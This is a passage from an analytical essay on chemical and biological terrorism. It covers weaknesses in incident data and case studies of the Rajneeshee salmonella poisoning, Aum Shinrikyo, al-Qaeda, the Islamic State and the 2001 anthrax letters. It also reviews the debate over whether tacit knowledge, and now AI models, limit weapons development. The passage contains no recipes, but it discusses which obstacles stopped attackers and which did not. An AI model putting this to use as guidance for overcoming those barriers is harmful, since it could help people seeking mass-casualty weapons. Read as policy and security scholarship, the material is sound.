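China's figure also shows how much one government can affect the data. Chinese authorities reported 22 events in 1998, all by a single group, and only two in the other 34 years. Those 22 events make up more than 7% of all the attacks in the database. Ackerman and Pinson (2016), in *Speaking Truth to Sources*, warn that governments may hide terrorism that embarrasses them, or exaggerate it to justify pursuing their enemies. They found that the number of weapon possession cases in Russia and Eastern Europe more than doubled when they included events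 with weaker sources.

Ackerman and Pinson rated the evidence for each of the 449 events that START had then recorded from 1990 to 2010. Only 223, about half, received the highest rating. Limiting the list to these events changed the share in which police caught the perpetrators by 13 percentage points. They also think that reporting on this subject tends to be sensationalized, which puts events on the list that never happened.

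*Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (1999) classes the famous stories about the Weather Underground, an American radical group, and the Red Army Faction, a West German one, as apparently apocryphal. Two years later, Carus still cited press accounts that the Weather Underground had tried to get germs to contaminate water supplies.

Hoaxes inflate lists of biological cases more than anything else. Of the 180 cases that Carus confirmed, 137 were threats or hoaxes, and most of those were false claims about anthrax in the late 1990s. START's seven levels include a threat only if the person making it had the agent, which may be one reason its biological count is lower than some others.

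Real cases are missing too. Journalists are less likely to report a failed plot than an attack, and Binder's researchers keep finding old cases that became public years later. A biological attack can also be mistaken for an ordinary outbreak. Ackerman and Pinson describe one event in which a disease killed dozens of people and nobody could establish whether the outbreak was deliberate. A criminal group released a fumigation chemical in Hawaiian nightclubs five times between 2015 and 2017, and even the long trial that followed produced no count of the injured.

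These errors have opposite effects. If many failed plots are missing from the record, more people have wanted these weapons than it shows, and a smaller share of them reached an attack. If many of the recorded plots are rumors, the opposite is true. The count of large attacks is the most reliable of these figures, because mass deaths from poison are hard to hide, except perhaps in a closed country or a war.

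### Unwilling, deterred or unable?

The counts show how rare the attacks are, but they give only some clues about whether lack of interest, fear of the consequences or inability keeps them rare.

The most revealing cases are the 32 plots that START's researchers know were abandoned. In at least 12 of them, a conventional plot followed, such as a bombing. These plotters still wanted to kill, despite the risk of punishment, and had decided that an ordinary weapon would do. In the other 20 cases, the researchers could not confirm a later plot.

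Binder suspects that many more attackers considered a chemical or biological weapon but used a conventional one instead, without anyone learning of the first plan. If so, more attackers have been interested in these weapons than the record shows, though their interest was often shallow. He also notes that a government might reasonably prefer not to push a plotter from poison to bombs, because the poison plot is less likely to work. A restriction that only changes the weapon used in a small attack may save few lives or none.

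The effect of deterrence is harder to detect. Binder says changes in the number of failed plots seem to line up with tougher enforcement. But failed plots fell a year or two after the Islamic State's attacks collapsed, so the group's decline explains the fall as well as policing does. Ackerman and Jacome doubt that terrorists respond to deterrence in the usual way, since most have no territory to strike back at. Insurgents who hold territory have more to lose from retaliation, yet many of the chemical attacks took place in their wars. Fear of punishment is therefore probably not the main thing limiting the use of chemical weapons, though it may have discouraged people who never appear in any database.

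Lack of capability is the most convincing explanation for why non-state actors rarely used biological weapons. Carus found abundant evidence that some people wanted to kill on a large scale with biological agents, and concluded that they lacked the capability. Insurgents with money, space and years to work used chemical weapons but did very little with biological ones. Binder gives their limited technical resources as one reason, but adds that they may also have judged biological weapons less useful. A group that expects to fail with a weapon will not try it, and outsiders may mistake this for a lack of interest.

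We can't tell from the actor database how much skill mattered, because START's researchers could not find out how educated 393 of its 541 people were. Of the other 148, 105 had at least some higher education. This does not mean that most perpetrators were well educated, since a reporter is more likely to mention a chemistry degree than the lack of one. Despite the missing data, Binder judges that these people generally lack significant chemical or biological skills.

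He also thinks that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. But database entries rarely record why a plotter gave up, so the counts can't show what stopped a particular plot or whether a restriction contributed.

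## Groups and individuals that tried, case by case

Five cases are documented well enough to show how far each attacker got and what got in the way, which can't be learned from the counts. Two of the attackers were religious sects, in Oregon and Japan. Two were jihadist organizations, and the last was whoever mailed anthrax to American newsrooms and senators in 2001. A restriction could have mattered in any of these cases only if it was in force and was the obstacle that actually limited the attacker. Otherwise the attacker evaded it, lacked the skill, ran out of time or settled for something simpler.

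### A commune with its own clinic

In 1981 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh bought a ranch in Oregon and built a town on it for about 2,500 people, with a hospital, a shopping mall and a police force. They soon fell out with their neighbors over land use, and in 1984 they tried to win control of the county government. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025), the commune bused in more than 3,500 homeless people to register as voters and planned to keep other voters at home by making enough of them ill.

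A nurse who ran the commune's medical corporation grew salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning, in a small laboratory that most of her staff didn't know about. In September 1984 members contaminated food in ten restaurants in The Dalles, the largest town in the area, making 751 people ill. Nobody died, but a pregnant woman and her baby barely survived.

Almost nothing restricted the group. The United States had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but until 1990 no federal law prohibited a private person from making a biological weapon. A clinic has ordinary reasons to keep such germs, and the commune obtained its supplies legally. Its leaders considered more dangerous germs but chose one that rarely kills, which suited a plan that depended on nobody suspecting a crime.

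The plan failed anyway. The county clerk stopped registering new voters, and the commune, still heavily outnumbered, lost the election. It then lost interest in poisoning people on this scale, partly because the attack was hard to repeat and health officials were paying closer attention.

Investigators concluded in November 1984 that poor food handling had caused the outbreak. When James Weaver, a congressman from Oregon, argued in a speech the following February that it was deliberate, critics called him paranoid and prejudiced. Members confessed to the attack and investigators found the laboratory only after the commune began to collapse in 1985.

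### Aum Shinrikyo's germs

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end, and later that his followers should help bring that about. No other known non-state actor has put as much into biological weapons. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement, cited Japanese government estimates that the cult had about $1 billion in assets. Most experts and officials the staff interviewed put its membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mainly in Russia. Its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 people, and its recruits included physicists, chemists and doctors from leading Japanese universities.

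The billion dollars overstates what the weapons cost, because much of it was property. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult was willing to spend millions on chemical, biological and other unconventional weapons, which is still far more than most terrorist groups could afford.

Most of what is known about the biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led for the Center for a New American Security. His team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them in detail about germs before, because Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical attacks that had killed people. Bleek worked on the early stages of the same project, so his account is not an independent check on it.

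The cult turned to mass poisoning after a humiliating defeat in the parliamentary election of 1990. That year it released what it took to be botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In the fall, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. They did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed work on biological weapons in 1992. In 1993 it released anthrax in Tokyo and tried botulinum toxin again, without hurting anyone.

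Lack of skill explains much of this. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained on viruses, not bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report on Danzig's study, senior members also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara, so he probably heard about failures late. The anthrax came from a vaccine strain, and members who accidentally inhaled it reported no ill effects.

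Rules played a small, indirect part. Aum did not order anthrax from legitimate collections because it feared police could trace the order, and it apparently tried and failed to steal a strain from a laboratory. Danzig's team suspects that a university contact supplied the vaccine strain. Fear of being traced may therefore have kept the cult from getting a dangerous strain.

Bleek thinks the cult would have failed even with a dangerous strain, because it faced several other obstacles. This makes it harder to say which barrier was binding. If each of several obstacles is enough to stop an attacker, removing any one of them changes nothing, so by a strict reading none is binding. A rule restricting access to dangerous strains would then look useless, as would every other obstacle on its own, even though together they stopped the cult. One of them could also disappear without anyone noticing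 the difference until the others weakened too.

Asahara concluded from the failures that American officials had exaggerated the threat of germ weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. By then the cult was putting more of its effort into chemical weapons.

### Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas

The chemists were much more successful. In June 1994 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, targeting three judges who were hearing a property case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five subway trains in central Tokyo. Early accounts reported 12 deaths. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, an official Japanese summary, counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. The Japan Times (2025) reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. ABC News'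 *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* puts the death toll from all the cult's attacks at 27.

Asahara wanted to bring on the end of the world. The cult had built a plant designed to make sarin in almost military quantities, but shut it after an accident in the summer of 1994, and it was still out of use at the time of the subway attack. According to Fox News, Danzig's team found that the cult never learned to spread any of its weapons with precision.

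Japan had no law against making chemical weapons. IPPNW, an international federation of physicians, pointed this out soon after the attack and argued that such a law would let police investigate at the earliest stage, before anyone is hurt. This is a good answer to the complaint that criminals ignore bans, because a ban makes the preparations a crime even if no criminal obeys it.

But the police had other reasons to investigate Aum and were slow to act on them. In 1993 residents near its Tokyo headquarters made complaints about a foul smell, 118 of them in a single day. Officials asked to see inside the building, and the cult refused. According to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*, the authorities already suspected the cult of abducting people but lacked strong evidence. Police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

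After the Matsumoto attack, the chief suspect was Yoshiyuki Kono, a machinery salesman who had called an ambulance for his wife, according to The Japan Times (2014). Yet within a month, the same police force had traced purchases of raw materials for sarin to a company the cult owned, according to FCCJ, the foreign correspondents' club in Tokyo. In October a detective disguised as a hiker collected soil near the cult's compound. On New Year's Day 1995 a national newspaper reported sarin residue there. The police planned a raid for March, but soldiers in the cult leaked the plan, and the Senate staff concluded that the leak prompted the subway attack.

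Japan passed a chemical weapons law 16 days after the attack. An earlier law would probably have helped the detectives, but it might not have prevented the attack, given how little the police did with the evidence they had. Aum did not evade a restriction on making sarin, because none existed.

Danzig called the police effort against Aum Shinrikyo "remarkably lax," but his team found that occasional police action led the cult to shelve its weapons programs several times. Arrests over a land deal set back the biological program more than any weapons law did.

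### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda had the protection of a government. It began working on biological weapons in Afghanistan in about 1999, when the Taliban ruled most of the country. Files on a computer that journalists bought in Kabul in late 2001 show that the group set aside only a few thousand dollars to start its chemical and biological project. Its scientists included a Pakistani microbiologist and Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree from an American university. The 9/11 Commission reported that Sufaat spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport.

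The American invasion ended the project within months, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence failures described the program as extensive and well organized, and said American agencies had known little about it before the war. The public record does not show that al-Qaeda ever had a dangerous strain, let alone a weapon.

Afghanistan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, but this made no difference to a group working under the Taliban. The project lasted only about two years before an army that had come for another reason stopped it. That was too short to tell whether lack of skill would have been the main obstacle, as it probably was for Aum.

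In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq used a much simpler method, adding chlorine, an industrial chemical, to truck bombs. The gas sickened many people, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the group soon gave up the tactic.

The Islamic State grew out of that branch. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, a city with a university and workshops. It used chlorine and later also made sulfur mustard, a blistering agent from the First World War. IHS, a company that analyzes conflicts, counted at least 52 chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria up to November 2016. The joint mission of the UN and the OPCW attributed two mustard attacks in Syria to it. The group's chemical attacks injured hundreds of people but killed few, far fewer than its guns and bombs did.

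The group had money and space but struggled to find experts. It drew on people living in the territory it held, including Suleiman al-Afari, a geologist at an Iraqi ministry who had hoped to keep his old job. It also seized one of Saddam Hussein's former chemical weapons complexes. *Non-State actors' pursuit of CBRN weapons* (2016) cites experts who thought the group probably couldn't make usable weapons from what was left there.

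Iraq and Syria had both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but no inspector or police officer could enforce it in Mosul, so stopping the group took military force. An American-led coalition killed one of the group's chemical weapons engineers, a veteran of Saddam's program, in January 2015. American troops captured al-Afari early in 2016, and air strikes hit the sites where the group worked. Iraqi forces retook Mosul in July 2017, and the attacks largely stopped as the group lost its territory.

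The chemical program lasted about three years and ended as the group lost the places that made it possible. But the group was also losing its experts, its money and the war at the same time, so nobody can say how much each loss contributed.

### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts 22 cases of anthrax between 4 October and 20 November. Eleven people were infected through the skin and eleven by inhaling spores. Five of those who inhaled spores died.

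In August 2008, nearly seven years after the anthrax attacks, the FBI announced that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, had carried them out. Ivins had killed himself the month before, as the FBI was preparing to file charges, according to CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011). The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he "acted alone," but no court ever tested the evidence.

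The department's summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal (2010), says that by 2007 investigators had conclusively traced the spores to a batch that Ivins created and maintained. A National Research Council committee disagreed that the link was conclusive. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) says that the FBI correctly identified the strain, but that the scientific evidence alone could not establish the spores' source. The committee's chair, Alice Gast, called the science "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated," according to Arab News. The FBI replied that its case rested on the whole investigation.

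These doubts weaken the case against Ivins more than the broader point about insiders. The letters contained a strain that research laboratories used, so the sender probably had access to a laboratory, or help from someone who did. If Ivins sent them, he needed no stolen material or new skills, because he had already worked at the Army laboratory for about a decade.

American rules at the time controlled shipments of dangerous germs between laboratories. They could stop an outsider from ordering anthrax, but Ivins had it legitimately for vaccine work. If he was the attacker, he followed the rules for obtaining anthrax and then broke the law by using it as a weapon. A restriction strict enough to stop him would also have stopped a vaccine researcher. The United States tightened its checks on laboratory staff after 2001 for this reason.

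One person with access to a laboratory would then have killed five people with germs, whereas Aum, with hundreds of millions of dollars, killed nobody with them. The sender may have been able to kill more. Several of the letters announced the anthrax or told the reader to take penicillin, and someone trying to kill as many people as possible would hardly have given a warning.

### Territory, insiders and time

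| Case | Place to work | Restriction in force | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | Own town and clinic | None on private possession | Chose a germ that rarely kills, then lost interest |
| Aum, germs, 1990–1993 | Own compounds | Weak law on biological weapons | Lack of skill, no dangerous strain |
| Aum, sarin, 1994–1995 | Own compounds | None on production | Accident, police pressure, then arrests |
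| Al-Qaeda, about 1999–2001 | Taliban territory | Treaty that nobody enforced | Invasion |
| Islamic State, 2014–2017 | Own territory | Treaty that nobody enforced | Shortage of experts, air strikes, loss of territory |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Probably a laboratory | Controls on transfers | Probably the sender's own choice |

Each attacker had somewhere to work undisturbed. The jihadist groups used conquered or friendly territory. The Rajneeshees and Aum found privacy inside democracies by owning land and keeping outsiders away. Japanese law also gave religious organizations strong protection, which made officials reluctant to interfere. Lucey (2021), in *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, a master's thesis comparing Aum with the Islamic State, concludes that a safe haven and the ability to change technical approach most increased the likelihood of a chemical weapons effort. The Islamic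 State showed that ability to change by using cruder agents than Aum did.

Insiders helped in several cases. The suspect in the anthrax case worked in a government laboratory, the nurse in Oregon ran a real clinic, and a university contact may have given Aum its vaccine strain. Aum's informants in the armed forces also warned it about the police.

Aum's chemists made more progress with the time they had than its biologists did. Danzig's team offered a rule of thumb that bomb makers need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. By that rule, Aum should have had a working germ weapon well before 1993. The rule probably fits people who already know the work, and Aum's biologists did not.

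Written information made less difference. Aum had university graduates and access to scientific journals, and it still failed with biological weapons. Its chemical work is a partial exception. Ikuo Hayashi, a doctor in the cult's leadership, traveled to the United States with his wife to collect documents on the use of sarin, so the cult evidently thought such documents were worth a long trip. Danzig's team thinks a trained chemist can get much further with written instructions than a biologist can. So instructions seem to have helped mainly people who already had most of the skill, at least in chemistry.

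### Five cases and the ones nobody knows about

With only five cases, anyone who looks for what successful attackers had in common will find something. It is more useful to compare them with groups that had the same advantages but did not build such weapons. Lucey mentions that the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, built submarines in the jungle. It had territory, money, time and engineers, but it is not known for chemical or biological weapons. Territory probably makes these weapons possible for a group that already wants them, but few groups want them.

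Experts have drawn the wrong lesson from Aum before. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American figures predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No such attack occurred. Concluding from Aum's failures that germ weapons are beyond any non-state group would also be generalizing from one odd case. Bleek warns that Aum failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, and that a later group might be less inept.

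The evidence on Aum is also poor in places. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* (Leitenberg, 1999) uses the case to show how misinformation spreads from one source to the next. Danzig's interviews corrected some of it, but the prisoners were recalling events from more than 15 years earlier. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018, so they can't be questioned again.

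Researchers mostly learn about groups that were caught or defeated. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a review of research on synthetic biology and security, found that studies of would-be bioterrorists always highlight their difficulties. Those difficulties were real, but the studies would also show this pattern if competent groups were less likely to be caught and studied.

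A biological attack may be easier to hide than a large nerve gas attack. Aum's releases of germs went unnoticed because they hurt nobody, and *Aum Shinrikyo and the Japanese Law on Bioterrorism* (Sugishima, 2003) reports that prosecutors never charged anyone for them. If the cult had stopped there, the releases might still be unknown.

The poisoning in Oregon hurt people, but trained investigators examined it closely and blamed the restaurants' food handlers. If the commune had not broken up, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history might still be recorded as an accident.

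## Why instructions were not enough

Aum Shinrikyo's biologists had money, university degrees and scientific journals, and they still failed to make an effective biological weapon. Government programs with far more of all three had similar problems. Scholars who study weapons programs largely attribute this to a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that instructions can't convey. If they are right, a rule that keeps instructions secret burdens the scientists who obey it and stops few attackers.

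The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who argued that science depends on know-how that scientists pass on through shared practice, as well as on explicit methods. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded using written sources alone.

### The bomb that physicists thought would be easy

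MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear weapons, whose basic principles the US government had published in 1945. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge is what they have not put into words, and perhaps cannot.

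The two sociologists studied the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and the spread of the bomb to other countries. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about how they worked. The interviews did not cover anything secret.

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material, and thought that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Plans from the fall of 1942 called for about 40 people, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of the study. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but many of the new people worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that technological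 skill had mattered as much as nuclear physics.

By the time of the study, five countries besides the United States had tested nuclear weapons, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the knowledge spreads easily. The Soviet and British programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design, and both ended up reinventing much of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought their evidence was strong but not conclusive, for reasons that also apply to biological weapons. Newcomers can learn from earlier programs how hard the task is. They can pick up many of the skills in civilian industry, and nobody can rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

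Their argument implies that humanity can partly lose the ability to make a weapon. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for two generations, the skill might die out, and a later government would have to reinvent them from documents alone. A ban can therefore weaken a capability by stopping people from practicing, even though no government could remove the instructions from the world's libraries.

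### Sending a weapon to another plant

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to bioweapons* (2014) is the most detailed work on biological weapons. It compares the programs of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefense at George Mason University, spent more than a decade on the research, including two years in Kazakhstan studying the remains of the Soviet program. She used archives and interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists.

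Her best example, which she retells in a more recent essay, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, is a transfer within the Soviet program. An institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to their own equipment, expertise and local conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The plant that received a Soviet smallpox weapon likewise could not make it until the weapon's designers came to help.

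This is strong evidence because the plant had almost everything people worry about a terrorist getting, including the instructions, the germs, trained staff and the support of a superpower. A group with only the instructions would be much worse off. But the Soviet army wanted a weapon that a factory could make reliably, a more demanding goal than most attackers would have.

In 2011 and 2012 American officials and scientists argued over whether to publish two studies of how bird flu might spread between mammals. Some feared that a terrorist could repeat the work after reading the articles. In her reply to four reviews of her book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that one eight-page article rested on ten years of preparation and four years of experiments by a large team (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). The American advisory board on biosecurity at first opposed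 publication, she writes, but reversed itself after a meeting of flu researchers brought out important details of the experiment that the board's own review had missed.

### Skilled people, teams and organizations

People often use "tacit knowledge" to mean an individual's skill at the laboratory bench. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* gives the example of pipetting small amounts of liquid, which any biology student does. Instructions may say to do it gently, but what counts as gentle depends on the material and equipment, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts. Experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure without thinking about it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that two people working side by side can pass on such a skill without either noticing.

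Other knowledge is spread across a team. When several people work on a project for years, each knows part of how it works and whom to ask about the rest. If the team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but what they knew together tends to disappear. Retirements can have the same effect. In the early 2000s the United States had trouble reproducing a foam it had once made for its Trident missile warheads, and costs rose, partly because specialists had retired.

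A team also needs an organization that lets it learn, and the programs in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book failed at this in different ways:

- The American program had no unified management, went through repeated reorganizations and was a low priority. After almost three decades it could research, produce and test germ weapons, but it had not made one that suited the military.
- In the Soviet program, the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. Rigid central planning encouraged staff to follow the approved procedure, and some faked results. Well-run facilities made progress, but it did not spread to the others.
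- Iraq started with reasonably good scientists, but the regime replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. The staff who remained worked under the threat of violence.
- South Africa's program had the freedom that the others lacked, and its director, Wouter Basson, used it to enrich himself.

Iraq filled bombs and warheads with biological agents before the Gulf War, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties, so she excludes these. By her definition, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded. Both had more time than most programs. Cross and Carus note that almost all state programs were short-lived, whereas the Soviet one lasted more than six decades.

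The roundtable's reviewers mostly agreed with her, but Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, raised two good objections. One concerns her standard of success, because a program can be very dangerous well before it meets an army's requirements. The Soviet program was still struggling to make proper battlefield weapons years after the 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, which he thinks could have killed tens of thousands of people in different weather. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the leak was an accident and that an agent is not a weapon until people can deliver it. That is a fair definition, but it means we can learn less from her cases about crude attacks than about military weapons.

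Hymans also asked how such a badly run program had achieved anything. He suggested its size and fragmentation might have helped by giving scientists somewhere to hide from Moscow. She answered that a few capable directors and politicians had worked around the system. Her framework has three internal and five external factors, which she says interact. With only five programs to compare, she can plausibly explain each outcome but can't show which factor mattered most.

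Kathleen Vogel, now at Arizona State University, reached similar conclusions in a 2013 book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* She criticized threat assessments that focus on technology and ignore the social conditions in which people use it. The two scholars have worked closely together, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also finds that making a militarily useful germ weapon takes more than money, recipes and equipment. It requires skills that the plant's workers had built up through experience.

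James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied the argument to the Biological Weapons Convention in a 2014 article, using Collins's categories of tacit knowledge. They argued that discussions of the treaty had neglected tacit knowledge, and that this neglect exaggerated the threat from dual-use biology and led to poorly designed policies. In a 2015 paper citing Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the United States asked the treaty's members to develop a common understanding of tacit knowledge.

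### Learning in secret

A government that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention must hide any germ weapons program. Critics usually count this as a weakness of the treaty, because a hidden program is harder to find. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding also makes the program less effective. Managers choose staff for loyalty over competence. They scatter the work to avoid detection, so teams can't easily learn from one another. Bad science survives because few people are in a position to criticize it.

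If she is right, a rule-breaker who evades the ban still ends up with a worse weapon that takes longer to make and costs more. The inequality for judging a restriction omits this benefit because it treats evasion as either a complete success or a complete failure.

The evidence for this effect is suggestive. In its last 20 years, when it was illegal, the Soviet program expanded greatly but never produced a weapon based on a genetically engineered germ. But the program had also been inefficient when it was legal. By the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American program, despite its 20-year head start. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought that a program with so many other problems was a poor test of what genetic engineering could do.

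Secrecy alone does not ruin a project either. The secret Manhattan Project succeeded, in part because Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, kept bureaucracy to a minimum and connected the work of different groups. He could also recruit the best physicists in the country for a cause they believed in, and the American government was not breaking any treaty. A banned program in a dictatorship has more trouble recruiting and organizing scientists this way. Secrecy probably does the most harm when it keeps a program's own scientists from talking to each other.

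Inspections can add to the disruption even when they find nothing. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the threat of an inspection or a police visit has led programs to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents. These interruptions harm both living germs and experienced teams. She also argues that export controls do more than block purchases. A program that has to buy from several sources ends up with equipment that does not fit together, and its staff may lack the skills to solve the resulting problems.

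Montgomery suggested that if germ weapons are so hard to make, governments might do better to let their enemies waste money on them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, because leaving a program alone gives its scientists the stability they need to learn, and because American intelligence has a poor record of judging how close such programs are to a working weapon.

She proposes telling people how hard the weapons are to make. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote that the group had become interested in them because "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. So careless warnings may increase *A*, the expected harm from attackers.

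This research supports restrictions on people and services more than restrictions on information. Rules on publishing burden compliant scientists, who need to read one another's work, and withhold only written instructions, which were never enough on their own. Employing former weapons scientists so that they don't sell their experience, checking who gets hands-on training with dangerous germs, and vetting companies' customers all limit access to skills and services that are hard to replace. These measures also burden real laboratories and can keep honest people out of them.

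### Do new tools replace skill?

Much of the case for tacit knowledge rests on the memories of people who worked with the tools of earlier decades. Los Alamos built its first bombs in the 1940s, and the Soviet program ended more than 30 years ago. Since then, ready-made kits have simplified many routine procedures, companies have begun making DNA to order, and gene editing has become much easier. Even in 2016, Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether the book's conclusions would hold for CRISPR, a gene-editing method that scientists developed as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing the book.

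Automation may matter more than any single technique. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international expert assessment, says that partly automated laboratories can cut the time for some experiments from months to hours, and warns that this may spread skills whose scarcity used to limit weapons development. Olvera reports that drug companies already use automated systems, but that experts have to calibrate each one for its task. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts she interviewed thought that general-purpose laboratory robots guided by AI could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

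One reader with laboratory experience told Olvera that she had exaggerated the problem, because basic coordination and ordinary training are enough for most such steps. This correction is useful because people who have spent years mastering a skill may overestimate how much of it a beginner needs, and most interviews in this literature are with such people.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) go furthest, arguing in their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that AI safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. In their view, what people call tacit knowledge is several separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives and working out why something failed. They say people can describe each of these in words, so an AI model can teach it.

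Brent and McKelvey support this with a case study and a test of AI models. The case study is of Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training and relied on the internet, but he completed a long and difficult project alone, solving unexpected problems as he went. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay that explains the paper's argument, reports that they consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses. In the test, they questioned three AI models from 2024 about a laboratory task relevant to dangerous viruses and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

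Breivik is a counterexample to the idea that nobody can learn dangerous practical work without a teacher. But he worked with chemicals, and in their study of Aum Shinrikyo, Danzig's team thought written instructions help chemists more than biologists. He is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded, so we can't tell how many others tried something similar and gave up.

In the test, the models could put the guidance into words, but nobody without training then tried to follow it. Laboratory trials have since addressed whether untrained people can follow such guidance. The best models are now far ahead of the 2024 models, so the part of Brent and McKelvey's argument about what models can explain is stronger today than when they made it.

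Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Under one definition in the literature, knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone expresses it in words. By that definition, a model that explains a skill well shows that the skill was not tacit, rather than conveying tacit knowledge. The definition doesn't settle whether a beginner who reads the explanation can do the work.

### The newest replies

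Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument in a recent essay. She accepts that people can put some tacit knowledge into words, but says this is only one of several forms. A beginner can't tell when an AI model's instructions contain a serious mistake, and even perfect instructions don't provide manual skill or the knowledge a team builds up together. She also objects that most assessments look only at the first stage of making a weapon, although the later stages need different skills and a program has to fit them all together. She notes that people have predicted since the 1980s that one technology after another would remove the need for expertise.

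Her point about mistakes will lose force as models make fewer mistakes, and her point about local conditions may weaken too. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can already give tailored advice in real time over video and audio, and can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. A model that can watch an experiment is more like a patient supervisor than a manual. The knowledge held by teams and organizations seems the hardest for AI to replace, although a group that needs fewer people also needs less coordination.

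Other experts remain divided. The introduction to Wiblin's interview with Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, says that the reassurance tacit knowledge once offered has been "crumbling" since 2025. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, still considers AI-assisted germ weapons a distant possibility. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* takes a position in between, arguing that AI could well help with design, but that developers would still have to test their work repeatedly in the real world and that moving from computer to laboratory remains a serious obstacle.

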